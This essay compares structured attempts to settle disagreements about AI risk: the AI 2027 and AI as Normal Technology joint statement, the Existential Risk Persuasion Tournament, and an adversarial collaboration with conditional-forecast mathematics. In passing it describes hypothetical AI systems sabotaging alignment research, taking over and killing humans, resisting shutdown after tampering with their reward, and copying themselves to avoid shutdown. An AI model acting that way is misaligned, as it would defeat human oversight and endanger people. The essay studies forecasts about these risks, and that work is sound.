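After the result, one reader of Christiano's post admitted they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". The forecast had exact terms and a clear outcome, but its connection to the original dispute was weak from the start.

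### What the participants took away

After the second conversation, Ngo said he understood the outline of Yudkowsky's views on goal-directed thinking much better, though not the details. Tallinn had learned a few new things, including Ngo's point about how little knowledge people inherit. Soares said the discussions had gone slightly better than he expected. Yudkowsky was less hopeful and said only that trying them seemed better than continuing to say nothing.

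These are gains in understanding. Nobody in the first two conversations reported changing their mind about how dangerous AI is, and nobody recorded probabilities before and after. Soares wanted a "before and after" of Ngo's picture of Yudkowsky's views, which would have measured how well Ngo understood those views, not whether he agreed with them more.

In 2023, Soares wrote that hashing out long-standing disagreements seemed of low value to him. One reply was that people had hardly tried a structured procedure, and the first two conversations give this some support. Over six to seven hours, Ngo and Yudkowsky found a claim that both called a crux, but they did not check how much depended on it or look for a further crux beneath it. A facilitator could have asked them to do both.

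But a more structured conversation would not have supplied the exercises that Yudkowsky thought his listeners needed, and no controlled study shows that double crux works better than an ordinary careful conversation. Soares could also be right about how to spend his own time even if a better procedure exists, because two researchers who resolve a disagreement after 50 hours may go back to the same projects. Other people may still benefit, because they can read the transcripts without spending those hours themselves.

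## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In 2025, two groups with opposed views of AI's future wrote a joint statement of what they agreed on. Readers of the 2021 MIRI conversations, by contrast, have to work out where the two sides agreed.

### Two forecasts from April 2025

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Lifland had been one of Carlsmith's reviewers. In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all programming by early 2027 at a fictional company called OpenBrain. China steals the company's best model, which makes its race with the United States closer. The systems then take over AI research, each generation building a better one, and within about a year they far surpass the best humans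 at every mental task.

OpenBrain finds signs that its systems are sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they don't slow down, and AI controls practically everything by 2030 and kills almost all humans with a bioweapon. In the other, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer design, which works.

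In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. The authors considered 2027 one of the most likely single years for AI to automate all human work, although their median estimates were later. They thought there was perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would develop the specific goals it has in the story. They also tried to write a happier ending in which people had much longer to solve alignment, but could not make the international politics realistic.

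Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took the opposite position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published the same month. They use "normal" to include even technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that a new AI capability affects society only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and a better model does not remove the limits on the later stages.

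Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Harms also arise mainly when people deploy AI, so society has many opportunities to prevent or limit them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so does not look especially hard.

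The two sides disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, was a crux. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, treated it as one in a July 2025 reply on the AI Futures Project's blog. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that it was not a crux for them, because a better technical design cannot overcome bottlenecks outside the AI. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes it at least a small crux for them too.

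### A failed search for disagreement

The joint statement grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. They looked for disagreements about the near future that both sides felt strongly about, and were surprised to find none.

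Carlini then wrote a first draft based on conversations with both sides at the workshop and elsewhere. The five authors (Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen) rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk Magazine on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

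This procedure makes it very likely that the participants recognise their own views in the result. It also showed the workshop participants that their opponents' short-term predictions were closer to their own than they had evidently expected. However, nobody published forecasts from before and after the exercise.

### Eleven points of agreement

The statement has eleven points. The table shows six of them, with what each side added.

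| Both sides agree | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI within ten years would not be a normal technology | Building it requires feedback from the real world, which limits the pace | It will more likely than not arrive within ten years |
| AI will soon reach expert scores on most existing benchmarks (standard tests) | High scores do not mean that AI can do the job | Some scores are important evidence about automating AI research |
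| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Its effects will spread like those of earlier technologies | Far more important AI will follow very quickly |
| Alignment is unsolved | Other ways of controlling AI will help | Those will fail as AI becomes superhuman |
| Current AI should not control critical systems | People will still have the job of controlling AI | Handing over responsibilities may make sense once AI is proven safe |
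| Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous | Bottlenecks such as a lack of real-world data may prevent rapid progress | Automated AI research will cause rapid progress |

The other five points are that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, that it may still fail at everyday tasks in 2029, that transparency and independent audits are beneficial, that governments need more technical expertise, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

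The joint statement shows a policy overlap that separate essays probably would not have revealed. Someone who reads only AI 2027 might expect its side to oppose the spread of AI, while AI as Normal Technology alone might suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for special oversight of AI companies. Both sides want companies to disclose their latest capabilities and safety incidents, but for partly different reasons. AI 2027 warns that a company could automate its own research before anyone outside notices. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, but disclosure also helps with the ordinary risks that concern them.

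### Agreements that can expire

Several agreements hold only until strong AGI arrives. The authors define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that does virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they all expect AI to work mostly as a tool and spread gradually, because automating one part of a job leaves people to do the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within ten years.

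The two sides therefore resemble F and G, who agreed about what would follow from a clear warning but disagreed about whether one would come. "Strong AGI arrives within ten years" is a double crux, but it is so close to the original dispute that it explains little. A more useful, underlying crux is whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't, whereas AI 2027 argues that companies can get there by automating their own research.

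Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen are more worried about AI taking over than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but they could be the first to stop supporting the agreed limits on AI control of critical systems such as power stations. They mention handing important decisions to AI in future, after rigorous proof that it is aligned or under control, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on deciding how to use AI.

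It may also be hard to tell when the agreements have expired. According to a footnote in the statement, the AI 2027 team thinks AI could stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their guide that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether the conditions have changed.

One reader of the Asterisk statement asked what evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's view. The reader also described an awkward middle case, in which AI does 60% to 70% of the tasks in AI research by 2027 but people still supply the creative ideas. It is unclear from the statement how either side would interpret this. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan had been more specific in an earlier debate,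 where he said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. The joint statement would have mapped the disagreement better if each side had named one such observation.

### Three bills

Suppose a lawmaker tries to use the agreed points to decide how to vote on three bills. The first requires independent auditors to test the most advanced AI systems during and after training. The second bans current AI from running nuclear power stations without human supervision. The third limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model.

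The statement clearly supports the first bill, since all five authors want regular audits at both stages. They also want protection for whistleblowers and independent safety researchers. But they do not specify what should happen if a system fails an audit, so the lawmaker could not tell whether to give auditors the power to stop a release. The statement probably supports the second bill too, but it does not define "critical systems" beyond extreme examples such as nuclear weapons and data centres, so a hospital that wants AI to decide which patients to treat first would not know whether the rule applies.

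The statement offers no guidance on the third bill. Its authors agree that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, but they do not specify a warning level or a response. These gaps matter because the two worldviews are most likely to conflict over costly measures such as a limit on training.

The predictions are also less specific than they look. The statement lists the benchmarks, so the scores are easy to check, but the concrete prediction is only that AI may "possibly" outscore the best humans on all of them by 2027 or 2028. People who put the chance at 10% and people who put it at 90% could both agree to that. Even a clear result would not favour either side, since both expect scores to rise and disagree about what higher scores would mean.

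### Does a joint text smooth over the dispute?

The statement seems to have attracted little direct criticism, but some objections to the wider search for common ground apply to it. Two months before it appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor had themselves warned that mixing the two worldviews could produce an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They saw each worldview as a coherent account of how technology changes society, so whichever side is wrong is probably wrong altogether. The statement mostly avoids this problem by specifying which side holds each view, and its authors call their long-term disagreements wild.

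A few passages in the joint statement do obscure more than they should. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor had called the debate about how fast AI is spreading "surreal", because the two camps could not agree even about the present. Yet in the joint statement, both sides expect AI to continue spreading "fairly gradual[ly]". Either AI 2027 had never disputed this, or the phrase is vague enough for both sides to accept. Alexander, whose reply had covered the speed of adoption, did not co-write the statement.

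Others think the long-term disagreement matters more than the agreements. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the only fundamental question left is whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. This leaves out timing. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most mental work eventually, but expect people to remain better at many jobs for at least 50 years. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, recalled their view that preparing for superintelligence is quite different from preparing for a normal technology. If so, a list of shared policies could make the choice between the two look less urgent than it is.

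Narayanan and Kapoor offer a reasonable defence in the guide. They consider shared policies more important than shared beliefs, and expect even the easy policies to be very hard to implement. If governments can't manage those, Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope for the radical measures that people worried about superintelligence want. They also found cooperation more productive than exchanging rebuttals online.

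### What has changed since

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's median forecasts for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By the joint statement, they had moved these to 2030, 2035 and 2033, citing events and improvements in their forecasting model. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%.

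Their forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited new models and faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. The biggest change came in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough at research to replace a company's whole human research team. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their most important evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. By their calculation, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

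All five authors had agreed, as one of the statement's eleven points, that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Only a year later, in a debate with the researcher Ege Erdil that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at above 50%, which undermines that point. He and his colleagues attribute their changes of mind to models and measurements, not to the joint work.

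Narayanan has changed his emphasis more than his position. The 2025 guide presented the framework as valid even if AI learned to improve itself, apart from the concession in the footnote. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. This moved the exception from a footnote to the main argument. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He does not appear to have credited the joint statement for the new wording. In October, on the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), he still argued for treating AI like earlier revolutionary technologies.

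At the end of the statement, the two sides promised to develop measurements that would show which future is coming. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) introduced CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, realistic tasks. The paper cites the joint statement as evidence that people with very different outlooks expect benchmarks to stop being informative. In the first CRUX test, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store with only one avoidable human intervention. None of the AI 2027 authors co-wrote the paper, so it is unclear whether CRUX is the promised collaboration.

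The project's second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), addresses the central dispute more directly. Agents spent six days on the main questions of two unpublished research papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. That result from July does not contradict METR's later estimate, because AI can speed up a company's research a great deal while people still supply the ideas. This is almost exactly the middle case the reader had asked about.

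Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Narayanan had said in July that he took recursive self-improvement seriously but was not "losing sleep over it". Both sides had warned about a secret acceleration, but this one is visible because METR's estimate is public. They never agreed on what governments should do in that case.

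## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The joint statement reports no forecasts from before and after its authors worked together. The Forecasting Research Institute had collected such forecasts three years earlier in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid people to forecast well and to persuade one another. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts worked on AI, and the rest worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-term risks in general.

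The 59 questions ranged from the cost of training the largest AI models to the chance of human extinction by 2100. Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus a random selection of the others.

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explains the procedure in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). It had four stages:

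1. Participants made their first forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions online and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise one last time.

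Participants also explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and produced more than five million words.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

For near-term questions, the institute set aside money to pay out in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, which is a rule that makes honesty the best strategy. One common version charges a penalty equal to the squared error, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 30% chance. If they report 30%, their expected penalty is

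0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If they report 10% or 50% instead, it rises to 0.25.

This doesn't work for 2100, because few people care about a bonus 78 years away, and nobody could collect one after human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had described ordinary forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, without seeing their answers, and scored better the closer they came. Someone who expects the other group to weigh the evidence carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same.

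Karger's team tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon resolve. A third of them earned nothing for accuracy, a third earned money for being close to the truth, and a third earned money for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. The experiment can't show whether paying people to match superforecasters also works for events 78 years away.

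Reciprocal scoring has a weakness when people expect the other group to be wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but expects superforecasters to say 1% will earn most by predicting 1%. The institute therefore also asked for each person's own probability, which did not affect their pay. Its report mainly uses those answers.

### How far the groups moved

The institute and Rose Hadshar give the final medians in a post about the AI forecasts. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Neither term covers a future in which AI permanently disempowers people without killing them, so both are narrower than existential catastrophe.

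| Final median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Working alone, participants first forecast the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. The gap later shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, while the ratio fell less sharply, from 12 to about 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters lowered their median slightly, moving further from the experts' original forecast.

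It is unclear whether the superforecasters' arguments were the reason the experts changed their forecasts. Karger mentions that growing public attention to AI safety at the time might have reassured the experts. The convergence was statistically significant only assuming the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful after months of team discussion.

The tournament also lost 51% of its experts and 19% of its superforecasters before it ended. The final medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they seem to include the last forecasts of people who had left. Someone who left in July could not record a change of mind in October, so the medians may understate how much people would have changed their forecasts. Karger doubts that the effect was large, because those who stayed hardly changed theirs either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues,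 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the results, concludes that neither side materially changed the other's views.

### What the written reasons revealed

Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments. Much of the case for a low extinction forecast was about the logistics of killing everyone. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. More worried forecasters answered that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by removing oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.

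The point about remote villagers is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe, but it has little bearing on disempowerment, because an AI could take control of the world and leave the villagers alone. Some of the superforecasters' confidence may therefore come from how the institute defined extinction, and might not apply to the broader question that AI safety researchers usually debate.

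The teams also disagreed about whether people would hand critical systems to AI. Some expected people to see this as too risky, while others thought the efficiency gains would be too large to refuse. They also disputed whether regulation would work and whether an AI would have any motive to harm people. One team's AI expert argued that a system that tampered with its own reward would then have to stop humans from switching it off.

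The two groups were much closer on what AI would be able to do than on its economic effects. The median year for advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about bottlenecks also concerns the step from AI's capabilities to their effects.

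After the tournament, the institute asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. Superforecasters gave 1%, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without that condition, and AI experts gave 6%, compared with 2%. These apparent increases may come entirely from the wording. The new question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify that AI causes the extinction, and in the main tournament the medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. The answers are therefore not clear evidence that the arrival of AGI is a crux for both groups, and even if it is, a sixfold gap between them would remain.

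Despite their different estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Weak engagement is part of the explanation. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time they no longer remembered the details well. They also never got to know their dozen or so teammates, who were mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant doubted that comment threads were adequate and wanted calls. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand.

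But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of even the most active participants changed their minds. The institute later tried to explain the gap with a smaller study on AI, which it reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

The groups may also have started from different reference classes, the sets of past cases that forecasters treat as similar to the one in question. Someone who compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, will start from a very low probability of extinction, while someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species will start much higher. In the summaries, sceptics cited base rates and failed predictions of AGI, while worried forecasters stressed how fast AI had recently improved. The historical record offers a clear reference class for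 extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, and the groups almost agreed on that risk, putting it at roughly 0.004% by 2100.

This kind of disagreement is hard to settle by exchanging evidence. Karger recalls an expert who cited the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. A superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinions, not evidence. Anecdotally, people were more willing to update when someone pointed out a specific fact they had overlooked.

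A third explanation is that people who already worry about a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection could also have made the gap look smaller than it is. Three superforecasters told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks. Selection can explain the initial gap between the groups, but it can't explain why the gap persisted.

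Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when they won't soon be proved wrong. They note that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. The overestimate suggests a bias, but the difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable would also forecast little harm at first.

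People's probabilities may also be less meaningful than they look. The institute asked several hundred members of the public about AI extinction by 2100, and their median was 2%. When it asked the same people again, after showing them the known probabilities of some rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million. That 600,000-fold drop is far larger than the eightfold gap between experts and superforecasters. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but the institute had not yet tested them this way when Karger was interviewed.

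### The first 38 results

People who use the forecasts often have to choose which group of forecasters to trust. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy used the tournament's forecasts of biological catastrophes to judge whether faster science is worth the danger, and his results varied greatly depending on which group's forecasts he used.

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (apparently counting each date as a separate question), and it reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts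 both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
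|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. Each result favours them by a factor of between two and four, and multiplying the factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single result.

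The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts were further off. In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

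### Why the scores don't settle the long-range dispute

As a group, the AI experts were more worried and more accurate on the AI questions. But across individual participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. That result combined AI questions with questions on other subjects, so it doesn't rule out a link between risk estimates and accuracy on AI alone. However, Karger had earlier found little difference between the short-range forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the least worried third. If both groups expect much the same over the next few years, events in those years can't show which group is right about 2100.

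Skill at short-range forecasting may not extend to longer periods either. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that in an earlier study of political and economic forecasts, both specialists and generalists became less accurate as they forecast further ahead. Not all good forecasters consider the risk low, either. A contributor to the forum discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* mentions Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, whose estimates were much higher.

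Reciprocal scores seem to favour the sceptics. The five AI experts who best predicted other people's answers gave a median probability of 0.24% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. But five people is a very small sample, and nobody knows whether skill at predicting other forecasters carries over to predicting events in 2100. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known.

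More of the questions resolve in 2030, though some will provide little evidence about which group forecasts better. Superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance that no AI catastrophe would happen by then, and experts gave 99.65%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. A more informative question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one. But it would be evidence about when AGI arrives, and the larger dispute is about what happens afterwards.

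## The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that its participants had talked too little, or that nobody had properly explained the case for AI risk to the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which opponents agree on questions or tests that could separate their views. It involved fewer people than the tournament and much more contact between them. The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it, and gave them eight weeks to find out why they disagreed.

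Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), considered four explanations for the dispute:

1. The two sides had not engaged with each other enough, or did not understand each other's arguments.
2. They expected different things to happen by 2030.
3. They expected different things to happen in the longer term.
4. They had deeper disagreements that go beyond AI, such as what counts as good evidence.

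The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025.

### Who took part and what they did

The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, all came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The organisers picked them because they had explained their forecasts well and cooperated with others. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, suggested the first candidates. The organisers expected everyone in this group to put the risk above 10%, but three of the 11 started at 10% or lower.

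The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. An AI that took permanent control but left most people alive would usually not count.

The organisers asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics had extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no equivalent programme for the concerned group, so the sceptics had more opportunities to change their minds.

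Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators stepped in if an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, much as in a double crux conversation. A moderator usually joined them and asked follow-up questions.

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They also considered some that AI experts had proposed for Conditional Trees, another of the institute's projects. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the best ideas into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, except for four that took about an hour each. The process produced 37 questions, all but one about events by 2030.

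### Could they explain the other side?

After the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared how each group described its own case with how its opponents described it.

The two accounts of the sceptical case were similar. Both included the points that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The accounts of the concerned case also shared many points, including rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and the incentives that make AI companies less careful.

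A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group's list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' version left this out. The omission matters because Lifland and Soares had raised the same point against Carlsmith's chain of premises. A concerned participant, Teshi (participants' names are aliases), had described the two ways of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one person who gave the omitted claim as one of the best arguments, so it may not have been central for the whole group.

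Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, but some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against the first explanation as "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organisers themselves judged the participants' summaries, and someone can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing. In a stricter test, participants would read anonymous summaries of their own case and try to tell which ones their opponents had written.

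### Small changes, mostly for other reasons

The sceptics' median forecast of existential catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The direction of the sceptics' change is unclear, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the sceptics' arguments explain little of the change. Three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected or allowed for. GPT-4 had just come out, and public concern was growing. If these three had kept their original forecasts, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

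Another participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over without quickly killing everyone. The question did not count such a takeover, so the lower number did not mean this person had become much more optimistic. A fifth had learned that the record of other human species dying out after *Homo sapiens* appeared was less bleak than expected. The sixth gave no reason.

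One sceptic doubled their forecast because most people's were higher, deferring to the group rather than responding to an argument. Another saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that the current forecast was too low. This reasoning is sound, because a person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later.

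Little change in participants' beliefs is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scientists who had taken part in such projects on other subjects clearly reported updating their beliefs.

### Turning a crux into a conditional forecast

To test the second explanation, the organisers needed to know how much each event by 2030 would change people's minds. For each possible crux, participants gave three probabilities:

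- P(U), the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 (U stands for "ultimate question");
- P(C), the probability that the crux event happens;
- P(U|C), the probability of catastrophe if the event happens.

These determine a fourth, the probability of catastrophe if the event does not happen:

P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) / (1 − P(C))

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. If it didn't happen, her forecast should fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

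The formula also exposes contradictions. If Alice had said 80% instead of 28%, the event would contribute 0.35 × 0.80 = 28% to a total risk of only 20%, and the fourth probability would be negative. The organisers asked people to correct such answers, then discarded 13 of the 647 sets of forecasts, six because they were still contradictory and seven because they implied a fourth probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

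A conditional forecast does not show what effect the forecaster thinks the event itself would have. Strict AI laws might make catastrophe less likely, but their existence in 2030 might also mean that AI had done something alarming. Most participants seem to have considered everything they would infer from an event.

### What an answer is worth to one person

The value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects to learn about U from finding out whether C happens. It averages the change in their forecast over the two possible answers:

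VOI = P(C) × K(P(U|C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × K(P(U|not C), P(U))

K is a standard measure of how far a new probability, p, is from an old one, q. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

K(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The study's figures use logarithms to base 10. K is zero if the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. For Alice, it is 0.00797 if the event happens and 0.00267 if it doesn't:

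VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045

This number means little by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compare it with the value of a crystal ball that shows whether the catastrophe will happen. The crystal ball would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so the question about AI copying itself is worth about 2.1% of the maximum.

Some questions are worth nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data include a forecast by Eve, a sceptic, about cyberattacks. The event required that at least half of the ten most expensive attacks before 2030 rely on AI, and that a security breach kill or injure at least a hundred people. Eve gave it a 15% chance, but put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not it happened. Both logarithms in K are then log(1), which is zero:

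VOI = 0.15 × 0 + 0.85 × 0 = 0

Eve might care a great deal about cyberattacks, but news about them would not change the forecast of catastrophe.

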